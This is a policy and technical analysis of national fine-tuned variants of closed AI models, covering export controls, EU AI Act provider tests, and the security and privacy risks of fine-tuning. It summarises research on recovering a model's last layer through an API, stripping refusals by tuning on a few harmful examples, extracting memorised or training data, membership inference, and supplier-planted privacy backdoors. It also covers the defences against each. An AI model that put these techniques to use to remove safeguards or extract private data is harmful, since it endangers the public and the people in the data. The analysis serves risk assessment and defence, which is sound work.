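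The ministry could probably keep using the variant, at least for a while. A licence requirement applies when someone exports, reexports or transfers an item, and keeping a file in Riga with the same holder and purpose is none of these. The letter would bind only its recipients, though Commerce could also write to the ministry and the telecoms company. Copying the files to a backup site in Estonia would be a reexport, and giving them to the Latvian police would be an in-country transfer. If Commerce again counted access as an export, even opening an account for a newly appointed judge could require a licence.

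The developer would not be able to send new weights, and it probably could not send a decryption key either, because American export rules generally treat the means of unlocking controlled technology like the technology itself. If the machine in Riga needed a key from the developer every time it started, the variant would run only until the next power cut.

Because the developer would control the keys, Washington could have the variant switched off. A hosted variant would be more exposed, since the developer might have to disable it the same day, as Anthropic did. A variant on a disconnected machine that the ministry could restart without the developer would keep working.

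### The European one-third test

The AI Act puts its duties on a model's provider, meaning whoever develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the market under their own name. The provider of a general-purpose model must document it and publish a summary of its training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk". The provider of such a model must also assess serious dangers and adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. Who counts as the provider therefore helps determine who must protect the weights.

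Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, someone who modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the modified model only if the changes significantly affect its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

A ministry may not know how much compute it took to train a closed model, and the developer may not disclose this. If the ministry can't estimate the figure either, the Commission uses a fixed threshold instead. This is a third of 10²⁵ operations (about 3.3 × 10²⁴) for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ (about 3.3 × 10²²) for any other general-purpose model.

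Very few national variants would pass the one-third test. Tuning the whole model uses about as much compute per token as pretraining did, so the compute ratio is roughly the token ratio. Meta trained Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens. The University of Tartu used 5 billion, or 0.25% of that, and the largest Japanese experiment used 100 billion, or 5%.

If a modifier crosses the threshold, the ordinary documentation duties cover only its modification, such as the new training data. The Commission chose a high threshold partly with the future in mind and acknowledged that few modifications would meet it at first.

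Tuning by the original provider falls under a different rule, which sets no compute limit. The Commission treats everything the provider does to a model after the start of its main pretraining run, or has others do on its behalf, as part of developing the same model. If OpenAI adapted GPT for the Latvian courts, even years of continued pretraining would not produce a legally new model. If the ministry hired its own contractor, the one-third test would apply. The test would probably also apply if the ministry uploaded its data to a hosted tuning service, because the ministry would be changing the model for its own purposes, even though the training would run on the developer's machines.

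Compute is a crude measure of how much a model has changed. A contractor could train away a model's refusals with a few hundred examples, using compute well below the threshold, and the result might be far more dangerous than the original. Since the test is only indicative, the Commission could still find such a change significant, but a contractor reading the guidelines would have little reason to consider itself a provider.

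The AI Act treats applications separately from the models they use. An assistant that helps judges interpret the law can count as high-risk, which creates duties for whoever provides or uses it. A ministry could therefore be responsible for the courts' assistant but not for the underlying model.

### One variant under both sets of rules

Suppose the base model for the Latvian variant took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train, and the justice ministry tunes it with 10²³ more. If the model has a trillion weights and uses all of them for every token, that is enough compute to tune it on about 17 billion tokens. This would be a large project, with more than the 10 billion tokens used for Harvey's legal model, but it would add only one part in 3,000 to the original compute.

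| Rule | The numbers | Result for the tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule (repealed) | A total of 3.001 × 10²⁶, against a line of 10²⁶ | Same category as the base model |
| American rules in December 2026 | No compute threshold for weights | No special category, but Commerce could require a licence by letter |
| EU test, original compute known | 10²³, against a threshold of 10²⁶ | The ministry does not become the provider |
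| EU test, original compute unknown | 10²³, against about 3.3 × 10²⁴ | The ministry does not become the provider |

Under the AI Diffusion Rule, which no longer applies, the developer would have needed a licence to give the ministry the weights, before or after tuning. Latvia belongs to the EU and NATO but was not one of the 18 favoured destinations, so the Commerce Department would have applied a presumption of denial. The developer could have avoided the licence only if the base model was no more capable than the best model with published weights.

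In Europe, the tuning falls short of the threshold by a factor of 1,000. The ministry would have to train the model on about 17 trillion tokens to reach it. That is more than Meta used for Llama 3, and a country that could afford so much training would have little need for another developer's base model.

The fallback figures can give a stranger result for a smaller model. If the original took 9 × 10²⁴ operations to train and the ministry knew this, the threshold would be 3 × 10²⁴, and the ministry's tuning would be far below it. If the ministry could neither learn nor estimate the figure, the threshold would drop to 3.3 × 10²², and the same tuning would be three times the threshold. The ministry would then become a provider because the developer had kept the figure secret, so it should ask for the figure before it starts tuning.

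The developer would remain the only provider of the larger model's variant, and would have a duty to protect it while its files sat on a telecoms company's disks. It is less clear whether that duty covers a copy that the ministry has altered itself. If it does not, the AI Act would not require anyone to protect those weights, and their security would depend on Europe's general cybersecurity law and the contract.

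## What access to fine-tuning reveals about the base model

A ministry that fine-tunes a closed model through a hosted service never receives the weights, but some people still worry that this access "leaks" the base model. They may mean that it exposes the weights, brings out abilities the developer withholds, helps a rival train a competing model, or reveals text the model memorised during training. Ordinary users of a hosted model can already do some of these things, so a developer deciding whether to allow fine-tuning needs to know how much more it makes possible.

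### Recovering weights through the interface

A hosted service can reveal some weights even without fine-tuning. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues used only OpenAI's commercial API to recover the last layer of two small models, ada and babbage, for under $20.

The last layer turns the model's internal state, a list of numbers, into a score for every token that might come next. In babbage the state has 2,048 numbers, while the vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens. Every list of scores is therefore a mixture of the same 2,048 patterns, the columns of the last layer's matrix. If someone collects the scores for a few thousand prompts, each list after about the 2,048th will be a mixture of earlier ones. The point where this starts gives the size of the internal state, known as the model's width. They can also recover the matrix from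 the lists, apart from an unknown mixing of its columns.

OpenAI's service showed the probabilities of only the few most likely tokens, but it let users make chosen tokens more or less likely. The team used this to work out the other tokens' probabilities. The costs rose with the model's price and size.

| OpenAI model | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|
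| ada | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | $2 | $12 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | $200 | About $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | $800 | About $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed the widths and asked the team not to publish those of the GPT-3.5 models. The team did not try to recover the last layer of either GPT-3.5 model, to keep the weights secure.

The attack recovered only the last layer. In a trillion-weight model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a width of 8,192, that layer has about 819 million weights, less than 0.1% of the total, and it can't produce text by itself. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to reach the layers below, because their effect on the scores is not linear. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after hearing about the attack. Simply preventing users from both adjusting the probabilities and seeing them in the same request makes the attack cost about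 ten times as much.

Fine-tuning access would reveal little more about the base model. A customer could compare the last layer before and after tuning, which might show how the provider's tuning service works but would not reveal the rest of the model. Rebuilding a base model from several merged variants requires the variants' files, which the provider keeps.

### Removing refusals with a few examples

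The evidence that tuning brings out withheld abilities is much stronger, because a little further training can undo a model's refusals.

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues used OpenAI's own tuning service to train GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful requests with compliant answers, for less than $0.20. They then tested it on 330 other harmful requests. The share of answers that a GPT-4 judge gave the worst possible score rose from 1.8% to 88.8%. For the open model Llama 2, the same share rose from 0.3% to 50% with ten examples and to 80% with a hundred.

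Later models have not become much more resistant. *RefusalGuard* reports that after tuning on ten harmful examples, the open model Qwen2.5-7B complied with 72% to 79% of harmful requests on three tests. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tuned six open models with 7 to 14 billion weights on a hundred examples. Each model refused at least 91% of harmful requests before tuning and at most 6% afterwards.

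Lee and colleagues then tried to protect the refusals by freezing the layers that seemed responsible for them, up to 40 of the 48 layers in one model. Fine-tuning the remaining layers was still enough to keep the refusal rate at 3% or lower. However, the freeze made the answers somewhat less harmful. In one model, a separate classifier rated 23% to 63% of them unsafe, compared with 89% to 95% without the freeze.

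These experiments test the refusals trained into the weights, but a provider that hosts the tuned model can still screen requests and answers. An ordinary user has to find a trick that gets past the refusals, and the developer can block the trick once it becomes known. If tuning has removed the refusals, the model answers harmful requests put in plain words until somebody retrains it or shuts it down.

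### When harmless data does the damage

A national variant is more likely to lose its refusals by accident. In 2023 Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions and answers, and the share of very harmful answers rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. They warned that a school might fine-tune a model as a tutor for its students and assume the original safeguards would still work.

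The most thorough test so far is *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026). Cao, Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned eight open chat models, with 8 to 32 billion weights, on five harmless public datasets and repeated each run three times. The rate of compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points in 84 of the 138 resulting models. In the worst case, a version of Ministral-8B, it rose from 24% to 92%.

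How much the refusals weakened depended heavily on the kind of data. Alpaca weakened them in all 21 runs that trained adapters for the seven main models, by a median of 22 points. Another set of general instructions weakened them in 18 runs, and a set of programming tasks did so in 15. School mathematics problems weakened refusals in only one model, and medical exam questions in none.

The fine-tuning method also mattered. Cao and colleagues compared adapters to full fine-tuning on two models, using the same three sets of instructions. The table shows the share of harmful requests that each model answered.

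| Model | Before tuning | With an adapter | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7% | 34–59% | 54–84% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.1% | 23–34% | 41–71% |

The adapters covered only part of each layer and were trained with different settings, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the adapter format. It still gives a developer another reason to prefer adapters for national variants.

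If the pattern holds for larger models, a variant that answers narrow questions about case law would probably keep most of its refusals. A general assistant for civil servants, tuned on thousands of helpful answers in the national language, would be more likely to lose them, because its training data would look more like Alpaca. Repeating the same tuning with a different random starting point also changed the share of harmful requests answered, by a median of 5 points and in one case by 26 points. A ministry that retrains its model on the same data should therefore test it again.

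Cao and colleagues also looked at why refusals weaken. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell harmful requests from harmless ones based on the original model's internal state, then applied the same probe to the tuned models. At the end of the user's request, the probe separated the two kinds almost perfectly in all 138 models, even those that answered most harmful requests. But a few tokens later, just before the answer begins, the models with weakened refusals kept a median of 38% of the original separation, compared with 87% for the others.

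So the tuned models still represent a request as harmful but no longer reliably refuse it. That would explain why ten examples can be enough, since the training only has to weaken the link between that representation and refusal. A probe that still works after tuning could also help providers defend against misuse by flagging harmful requests while the model runs.

Counting refusals can miss some of the harm fine-tuning does to a model's safety. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini still refused many harmful requests after tuning on ordinary data, but some of its answers were more toxic. One tuned version produced a death threat about voting, which the original model had not. A government testing its variant should read the answers as well as count the refusals.

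### OpenAI's worst-case test

Removing refusals is dangerous only if the model has dangerous abilities. Before OpenAI released its open model gpt-oss-120b, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to estimate how much harm a capable attacker could do with it (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They assumed the attacker had good engineers and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but not the means to train such a model from scratch.

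The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, while it kept its general abilities. They then trained it further in biology, using web browsing and expert data, and in hacking, using 264 practice challenges.

The biology training raised the model's scores substantially, partly because the model had stopped refusing to answer. But the tuned model beat OpenAI's closed model o3 on only one of four internal tests, by a single point, and did about as well as o3 on outside tests from the non-profit SecureBio. The hacking training hardly helped. None of the models tested, including o3, could complete a simulated attack on a computer network without hints. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says that the company's safety advisers reviewed the work and concluded that the tuned model did not reach "High" risk in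 either area. For biology, "High" means that a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known threat.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that a more determined attacker might do better, because they used limited training data and fairly simple tools. But the results suggest that tuning mostly brings out abilities a model already has, so the risk of letting a partner tune a model depends mainly on how capable the base model is. The result for gpt-oss was reassuring because that model was weaker than o3, which was itself below the "High" level. The same result can't be assumed to hold for a model like Anthropic's Mythos, whose hacking abilities alarmed the Commerce Department in June 2026.

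### Training a rival on the model's answers

Developers say rivals already distil their models on a large scale. In February 2026 Anthropic said three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed about 13 million of them to MiniMax, which later built an Arabic model for Saudi Arabia's Humain. That month OpenAI also told a US House committee that DeepSeek was still trying to distil its models, and Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at Gemini's reasoning.

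These companies have a commercial interest in accusing their competitors, and outsiders can't check the account records. But the campaigns they described relied on ordinary access to the hosted models. Distillation requires many good answers, which anyone with enough accounts can buy without permission to tune the model.

A less restricted national variant might give a rival better training data in some subjects. If the general model refuses questions about software flaws, a variant that answers them could supply thousands of examples for training a hacking model. In ordinary programming, mathematics or science, the general model already answers almost everything a rival would ask. The variant's answers in those subjects might even be worse, if the tuning had damaged its skills or the partner country had received an older model.

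Where the variant runs probably matters more than which requests it refuses. Anthropic could detect the campaigns because the requests passed through its own systems. If the variant ran on a disconnected machine in a partner's building, only the partner would see the requests. If the 16 million exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens each, they totaled 32 billion tokens. A single server generating 5,000 tokens a second could produce that many in about two and a half months, and the partner would not need any fraudulent accounts.

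A partner who could decrypt the weights could also collect better data for training a student model. Developers often show users only a summary of a model's reasoning, and they restrict access to token probabilities, partly because of attacks like the one on the last layer. Someone who runs the model freely can record its full reasoning and the probability of every possible token, which provides more information for training than the finished answer does.

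### Extracting memorised text

Language models memorise some of their training data word for word. In 2023 Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues spent about $200 on queries that got ChatGPT to output more than 10,000 distinct passages from its training data, including some people's contact details. They used an unusual prompt that made the model stop behaving like an assistant and continue text as a raw pretrained model would. OpenAI blocked that prompt, but this did not remove the memorised text from the weights.

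Fine-tuning can also undo the post-training that keeps a model from reciting its training data. In a later version of the study, the same team recovered training data from ChatGPT by fine-tuning it through OpenAI's service. In 2026 Niloofar Mireshghallah, Tuhin Chakrabarty and their co-authors fine-tuned GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro on a writing task, and the fine-tuned models reproduced long passages from copyrighted books that were not in the fine-tuning data.

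However, ordinary access can be enough to extract some books. In January 2026, Ahmed Ahmed, A. Feder Cooper and colleagues at Stanford extracted nearly all of the first Harry Potter novel from Claude 3.7 Sonnet without fine-tuning it. They first had to get past the model's refusals, and they recovered far less from GPT-4.1. Fine-tuning therefore seems to make extraction easier and more reliable.

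The consequences for the developer are mostly legal. Extracting a published novel from the model could support a publisher's lawsuit, but it reveals no secret and doesn't help anyone build a frontier model. Private material that the developer licensed, or personal details that it failed to remove, would be more sensitive. The state's own records become a concern only after someone trains a variant on them.

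### Screening the data and testing the result

A provider that runs the tuning can check the customer's examples before training, but the filters available in 2023 were poor at this. When Qi and colleagues ran 100 openly harmful requests through OpenAI's moderation tool, it flagged 17, and two other tools flagged 4 and 6. GPT-4, when asked to judge the same examples, flagged all 100. A capable model can therefore catch crude attempts, but the provider has to let it read everything the customer uploads.

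*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) describes an AI agent, based on Claude Sonnet 4, built to detect harmful fine-tuning. The agent could read the training data, question the model before and after tuning, and run a set of harmful test requests. It then rated the risk from 0 to 10. The researchers ran 20 audits on each of eight harmful and five harmless models, all tuned through OpenAI's service. All eight harmful fine-tuning jobs had passed the existing checks, so a filter that looks at each example separately is not enough.

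With all its tools, the agent caught 56.2% of the harmful cases at a false alarm rate of 1%. A simpler version, which could only read the data and question the models, caught 20.3% at the same rate. Each of its audits cost about $1, while the fine-tuning cost an average of $120. Combining ten of these audits under a supervising agent raised the detection rate to about half with no false alarms, but presumably cost at least ten times as much.

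At these prices, a provider could easily afford to audit every national variant. The detection rates are less impressive, and the false alarm rate is uncertain because it comes from 100 audits of only five harmless models. One of the five was tuned on Kashmiri, a language with little text online, and it sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, although its answers were not very useful. The agent often gave harmless models like this one high risk scores. A provider that audits national variants should expect many such borderline cases, and would need staff who can read the languages involved to settle them.

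### Repairing the refusals

A provider can also try to preserve or restore the refusals, most simply by mixing examples of proper refusals into the customer's data. When Qi and colleagues added 100 refusal examples to 100 harmful ones, the share of very harmful answers fell from 91.8% to 23%. For the harmless Alpaca data, adding 500 refusal examples reduced the share from 31.8% to 19.7%, still well above the 5.5% before tuning.

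The freezing method failed against deliberate attacks, so it could not protect a developer whose partner meant to remove the safeguards, but it could help a ministry that had overlooked a few harmful records in its training data. When only 5% of the examples were harmful, a Llama model with frozen layers still refused 74% to 92% of harmful requests and also learned its task. When 15% were harmful, it refused only 8% to 14%.

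Other methods change the training itself. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) tests one such defence on five models. The probability that a model would begin its answer with a refusal was 52–92% before harmful tuning, 3–7% after harmful tuning without the defence, and 34–77% after harmful tuning with it.

Repairs can remove some of the ability the customer wanted. In *SLDR*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) compared several defences on a Llama model tuned to judge whether film reviews were positive. Up to a fifth of the training data was harmful. Without a defence, 11.5% of the model's answers to harmful requests were unsafe on average. An older defence called Lisa reduced this to 1.7%, but accuracy on the reviews fell from 92% to 74%. Their own method reduced it to 0.08% with almost no loss of accuracy.

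Zhang and colleagues train a small repair adapter on two of the model's layers. The software compares the model's internal state on each incoming request with its state for known harmful and harmless requests, and switches on the adapter only if the request looks harmful. This works for much the same reason as Cao's probe, since the tuned model still represents harmful requests differently from harmless ones. The method leaves the model's ability to sort film reviews intact, but that is an easy task, and the method might do more damage to a model that has to draft legal opinions. The provider also has to control the running model, because anyone who holds the files could leave the adapter switched off.

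### Which models customers can tune

Developers can most reliably keep customers from unlocking a dangerous ability by not letting them fine-tune the models that have it. In November 2025 the developers differed on this, according to a comparison by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety.

| Developer | Best model in the comparison | Models customers could tune |
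|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro and four smaller or older Gemini models |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | Three GPT-4.1 models and o4-mini |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude 3 Haiku, through Amazon |

Of the three companies, only Google let customers tune its best model. Anthropic was the most cautious, offering only a small model from 2024. The comparison is a year old and all three have released stronger models since, so it shows their policies at the time, not what a ministry could tune today.

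OpenAI is also retiring the models on its list. Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026) reports that the shutdown included the smallest GPT-4.1 model and fine-tuned versions of the retired models. The other two models on the list will leave OpenAI's API on January 14, 2027, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026). Retirement limits how long a badly tuned variant can do harm, but it also forces a government to repeat its tuning and testing every year or two.

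A ban on outside tuning still allows national variants, because the developer can do the tuning itself. The developer can then choose the method, add examples of refusals and release the model only after it passes the tests.

### Comparing the three arrangements

The risks depend on who tunes the model: the developer, the customer through a service, or a partner with its own copy of the weights. The last column applies to a partner that can decrypt the weights and run them on any machine.

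| Risk | Developer tunes and hosts | Customer tunes through a service | Partner holds usable weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed weights | Very low | Very low | The partner already has them |
| Lost refusals | Mostly accidental, and the developer can test and repair | Accidental or deliberate, though the provider can still filter requests and answers | The partner can remove the refusals and need not run any filters |
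| Distillation | The developer can log and limit requests | Much the same, unless the customer is exempt from monitoring | Unlimited, with full reasoning and probabilities |
| Memorised text | Output filters can block long passages | Tuning makes extraction easier, but filters still help | The partner can search without limits |

Developer-run tuning is the safest for the base model, but it is hard to combine with sovereign data. If a ministry will not let an American company read its court records, the company can't screen them before training. Testing only the finished model is much weaker than also screening the data. Egler's agent caught 1.4% of harmful cases when it could question the models but not see the data, and 19.4% when it could only run the standard set of harmful requests. One compromise would be to run the auditing agent inside the ministry's data centre and send the developer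 only its risk score and a short explanation. The developer would then have to trust that the ministry had shown the agent all the data.

If the partner holds usable weights, the developer has to build any protection into the model beforehand. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes a method that repeatedly simulates harmful tuning and trains the model to stay safe afterwards. It was tested on an open model with 1.5 billion weights and three sets of harmful data. In the best case on one common test, it reduced the share of harmful requests the model answered after tuning from 56% to 18%. In the worst case, the share fell only from 76% to 71%. Three older defences mostly did no better than no defence. A developer that gives a partner usable weights should therefore assume that the partner can use every capability the model has.

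## What a variant trained on national data reveals about that data

Fine-tuning also creates a risk for the state. A variant trained on court files or health records keeps traces of them in its weights. Anyone who can run or inspect those weights, such as the developer, the hosting company or a thief, may be able to work out what was in those files or records.

### Testing for a single record

Membership inference is an attempt to determine whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Learning this can be harmful in itself. If a health ministry tuned a model on the files of psychiatric patients, anyone who could show that a man's file was among them would know that he had been a patient.

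The simplest version measures the model's loss on the record. This is the average of −log p over the record's tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Training lowers the loss on the training records, so a low loss suggests membership. But a formulaic document has a low loss in almost any model. An attacker who also has the base model can correct for this:

score = loss under the base model − loss under the tuned model

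A large drop suggests that the record was in the tuning data, however predictable its wording.

In *LoRA-Leak*, Ran, He and colleagues (2025) tested how well such attacks work on adapters. They tuned GPT-2 XL, Pythia-2.8B and Llama-2 7B, open models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights, on 8,000 to 10,000 examples from each of three datasets. Then they tried to tell 512 training records from 512 records outside the training data. The table gives the best result for Llama-2 after three passes through the data. The result is the chance that a random training record scores higher than a random outside record, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

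| Tuning data | Without the base model | With the base model |
|---|---|---|
| News articles | 0.735 | 0.765 |
| Chatbot conversations | 0.687 | 0.721 |
| Medical exam questions | 0.689 | 0.775 |

These attacks are much better than guessing but far from reliable. The figure approached 1 after ten passes over the training data, but by then the model had also become worse at its task, so a competent ministry would have stopped training earlier.

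*Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) describes a later attack that is much stronger against full fine-tuning. The attack uses only tokens where the tuned model's top prediction is wrong. Training raises the probability p of the right token by an amount that depends on 1 − p, so it has a large effect where the model was wrong and little where it was already right. The attack's score divides the total upward movement at those tokens by the total downward movement, again relative to the base model. The paper sets the threshold so that 1% of records from outside the training data would trigger a false alarm, and tests models tuned on 10,000 news texts.

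| Model | Training records found after full fine-tuning | With an adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million weights) | 82.6% | 1.5% |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion) | 98.6% | 7.7% |
| Llama-2 (7 billion) | 99.0% | 17.6% |

Adapters leak far less, but the advantage shrinks as models get larger, and nobody has published the same comparison for a frontier model. The advantage also depends on the data. When the team tuned Llama-2 with an adapter on a different news dataset, the attack found 46.7% of the records.

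An attack with a 1% false alarm rate is less reliable when few of the files tested were in the training data. Suppose someone tests 10,000 files, of which 100 were in the training data. The attack would raise about 99 false alarms. Against the fully tuned Llama-2, it would also find 99 of the training files, so half the files it flagged would be correct. Against the adapter, it would find about 18, and only 15% of the flagged files would be correct.

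A large national archive would probably be safer than these small datasets. Membership inference barely works on the enormous text collections used for pretraining, which a model typically goes through only once or a few times. However, a single pass doesn't guarantee safety, since Ilić and colleagues found more than half of the training records in one experiment after just one pass.

All these attacks need the probabilities the model assigns to a given text. Ran and colleagues did not test closed hosted models, because services such as OpenAI's do not provide those probabilities. The developer, which always has the base model, is therefore best placed to run the attack on a closed national variant. A thief who took only a merged variant would have to compare it with some other model, and would probably do worse.

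### A sealed name in a court judgment

In an invented example, the Latvian justice ministry tunes a courts variant of a model on 100,000 full judgments. A few hundred name child witnesses whose identities a court has sealed, and the public versions print only an initial. Someone who suspects that a witness is one of three people can insert each name into the public text and compare the probabilities that the variant and the original model assign to it there.

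| Name inserted | Probability under the base model | Under the variant | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 8,000 | 1.25 times |
| Candidate B | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 1,500 | 1.3 times |
| Candidate C | 1 in 5,000,000 | 1 in 40,000 | 125 times |

B has a common name, so both models assign it the highest probability of the three. But only C's name became much more probable after tuning, which suggests that the variant learned it from the sealed text. C could instead be a lawyer who appears in many other judgments, so a careful attacker would also try the name in unrelated cases.

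This search needs the models' probabilities. Without them, a less technical person, such as a clerk with an ordinary account, could with luck get the name by pasting in the start of the judgment and asking the variant to continue.

### What the weights show about the whole collection

Weights can also reveal facts about a dataset as a whole, such as its size. In *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights*, Salama, Kahana and colleagues (2024) estimated how many images were used to tune the image generator Stable Diffusion. Adapters trained on fewer images tended to contain larger numbers, probably because the model overfits a small set faster. The team trained adapters on sets of known size and recorded the strength of the main patterns in each layer. For a new adapter, they found the closest match for each layer and chose the dataset size that came up most often.

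For training sets of one to six images, the estimated number of images was off by 0.36 on average. For sets of up to 1,000 images, the estimate was right 92% of the time, but the method chose from only five sizes: 1, 50, 100, 500 and 1,000. These results are for image models and may not apply to text models. The attacker also needs the base model to train the comparison adapters, so a thief who had only a ministry's adapter could not use the method.

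Early evidence suggests that the weights of language models reveal the mix of subjects in their tuning data. In *WARP*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tuned BERT and GPT-2, two small, old models, on 5,000 texts in known proportions. They then estimated those proportions from the weights before and after tuning, using sample texts from the same source. The average error per category was about 5 percentage points for BERT and 10 for GPT-2, compared with 15 if equal shares were assumed. *Diff Mining* (2026) describes a simpler comparison, which ranks the tokens that tuning made more likely across many texts.

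The size and mix of the data in a court archive are hardly secret, but an interior ministry might need to keep those details secret for its own data. Even without recovering any files, a foreign intelligence service could learn something from finding out that a third of a police model's training data concerned one port or one minority.

### When the supplier tampers with the base model

So far this section has assumed that the supplier leaves the base model unaltered. A supplier that alters it before a ministry starts tuning can learn much more. Sami, Sen and Güler (2026) show in *MineGrad* how this can work when the customer trains an adapter on its own premises and sends back only the updates, which are the proposed changes to the adapter's numbers. This arrangement, called federated learning, is meant to keep data private. Normally each update mixes information from all the tokens in a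 text, which makes the text hard to recover.

MineGrad prevents the mixing. The supplier sets the base model and the adapter so that each column of the matrix B responds to one position in the text. The update for that column is then approximately

update = k × (x + e)

where x is the list of numbers that stands for the word in that position, e is a code for the position, and k is a constant. The supplier chose e and can work out k, so it can divide by k, subtract e and look up the word that matches x. An adapter of rank 4 reveals four words per layer, and four layers reveal sixteen.

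On 16-token texts, the attack recovered nearly every word from three of the four small language models in the main test, and most words from the fourth. When each update combined 64 texts, the attack still recovered 42% to 52% of the tokens. Longer texts were harder to recover, and the attack failed when the customer capped the size of its updates, which is called clipping. The tampering is also not designed to keep the model useful. A ministry would probably notice this if it tested the base model before training, but if it noticed only after the first round, it might already have sent the data.

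The MineGrad attack assumes that the developer controls the base model and sees the updates. If a ministry uploads its records to a hosted tuning service, the developer already has them and doesn't need the attack. If the ministry sends nothing back, the attack does not work. It matters when the ministry compromises by keeping the records in the country and sending the developer only the updates. That compromise is less safe than it sounds, because the ministry would still have to trust the developer.

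Other attacks need only the finished weights, not the individual updates. *Privacy Backdoors* (Feng and Tramèr, 2024) describes how a supplier can alter a base model so that some units each capture one training example and then switch off. The update to such a unit's weights is the example multiplied by some number, and the update to its bias (a constant the unit adds) is that number. Dividing the weight update by the bias update gives the example. Since the unit stays off for the rest of training, the supplier can do this division months later from the finished weights. The attack recovered dozens of examples from small text and image models after full fine-tuning.

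Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs*, also extracted training data without access to the tuned models' weights. They first trained open models with 3 to 32 billion weights to recite training questions in response to a secret instruction, and the models still did so after someone else tuned them on new data. By querying the tuned models, the researchers recovered up to 76.3% of 5,000 private questions word for word. The models did as well as before on general tests, so a customer would have had little reason for suspicion.

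| What the supplier gets back | Attack | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Updates during training | Sami and colleagues | Fails if the customer clips the updates |
| The finished weights | Feng and Tramèr | Not tested on adapters |
| Answers to its own questions | Zhang and colleagues | Works only if the customer trains on the questions as well as the answers, and takes 100,000 requests or more |

These laboratory demonstrations are not evidence that a developer has done this to a customer. OpenAI or Google would risk its whole government business if someone found such a trap. But a government might worry that an intelligence service could order a supplier to set one, and the government would have little chance of finding it in a model with a trillion weights. Another paper with the same main title, *Privacy Backdoors* (2024), recommends checksums, short codes that show whether a file is the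 one the developer released. A checksum would reveal tampering by a middleman, but not by the developer.

### Removing names and adding noise

The most direct defence is to remove identifying details before training. If the ministry replaces the witness's name with a placeholder, the variant can't learn it from that judgment. But the village, the school and the mother's job may still identify the child. Software also misses some names. If 100,000 judgments contained two million names and a program caught 99.5% of them, 10,000 would remain. For the few hundred sealed cases, it would be worth paying clerks to check every page.

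Differential privacy gives a mathematical guarantee instead. It requires that the result of training be nearly the same whether or not the data included any one record. *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the standard definition. For a training method M, two datasets D and D′ that differ by one record, and any set S of possible results:

Pr(M(D) in S) ≤ e^ε × Pr(M(D′) in S) + δ

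A smaller ε means more privacy, and δ is a small allowance for failure. Ignoring δ, including a record can make any result at most about 2.7 times as likely at ε = 1. At ε = 8, the limit is almost 3,000 times, which is a weak formal guarantee. During training, the program caps each example's influence on an update and then adds random noise.

When Ran and colleagues tuned Llama-2 this way, the scores of their attacks fell to between 0.51 and 0.54, close to guessing, even at ε = 10. But training took 7 to 31 times as long, and the model learned less. On the medical questions, its loss on new examples rose from 0.95 without the protection to 1.09 at ε = 10 and 1.47 at ε = 0.1.

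The loss in quality varies widely. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) reports that at ε = 8, the score of a Llama model with a billion weights fell from 0.90 to 0.77 on sorting news, and from 0.80 to 0.48 on judging whether one sentence follows from another. *DP-SelFT* (2026) cites losses of only several points on standard language tests for adapters. In the medical experiments of *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026), most of the lost accuracy came from the tuning itself, and the noise added a smaller loss. A ministry would have to measure the loss on its own task.

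The guarantee covers only one record at a time, so if five related judgments contain the witness's sealed name, the limit at ε = 1 rises from 2.7 to about 148. The reassuring results at high values of ε also assume that nobody has tampered with the base model. With a tampered model, Feng and Tramèr got leakage close to the theoretical maximum, and they warn against using high values of ε unless the customer trusts the supplier.

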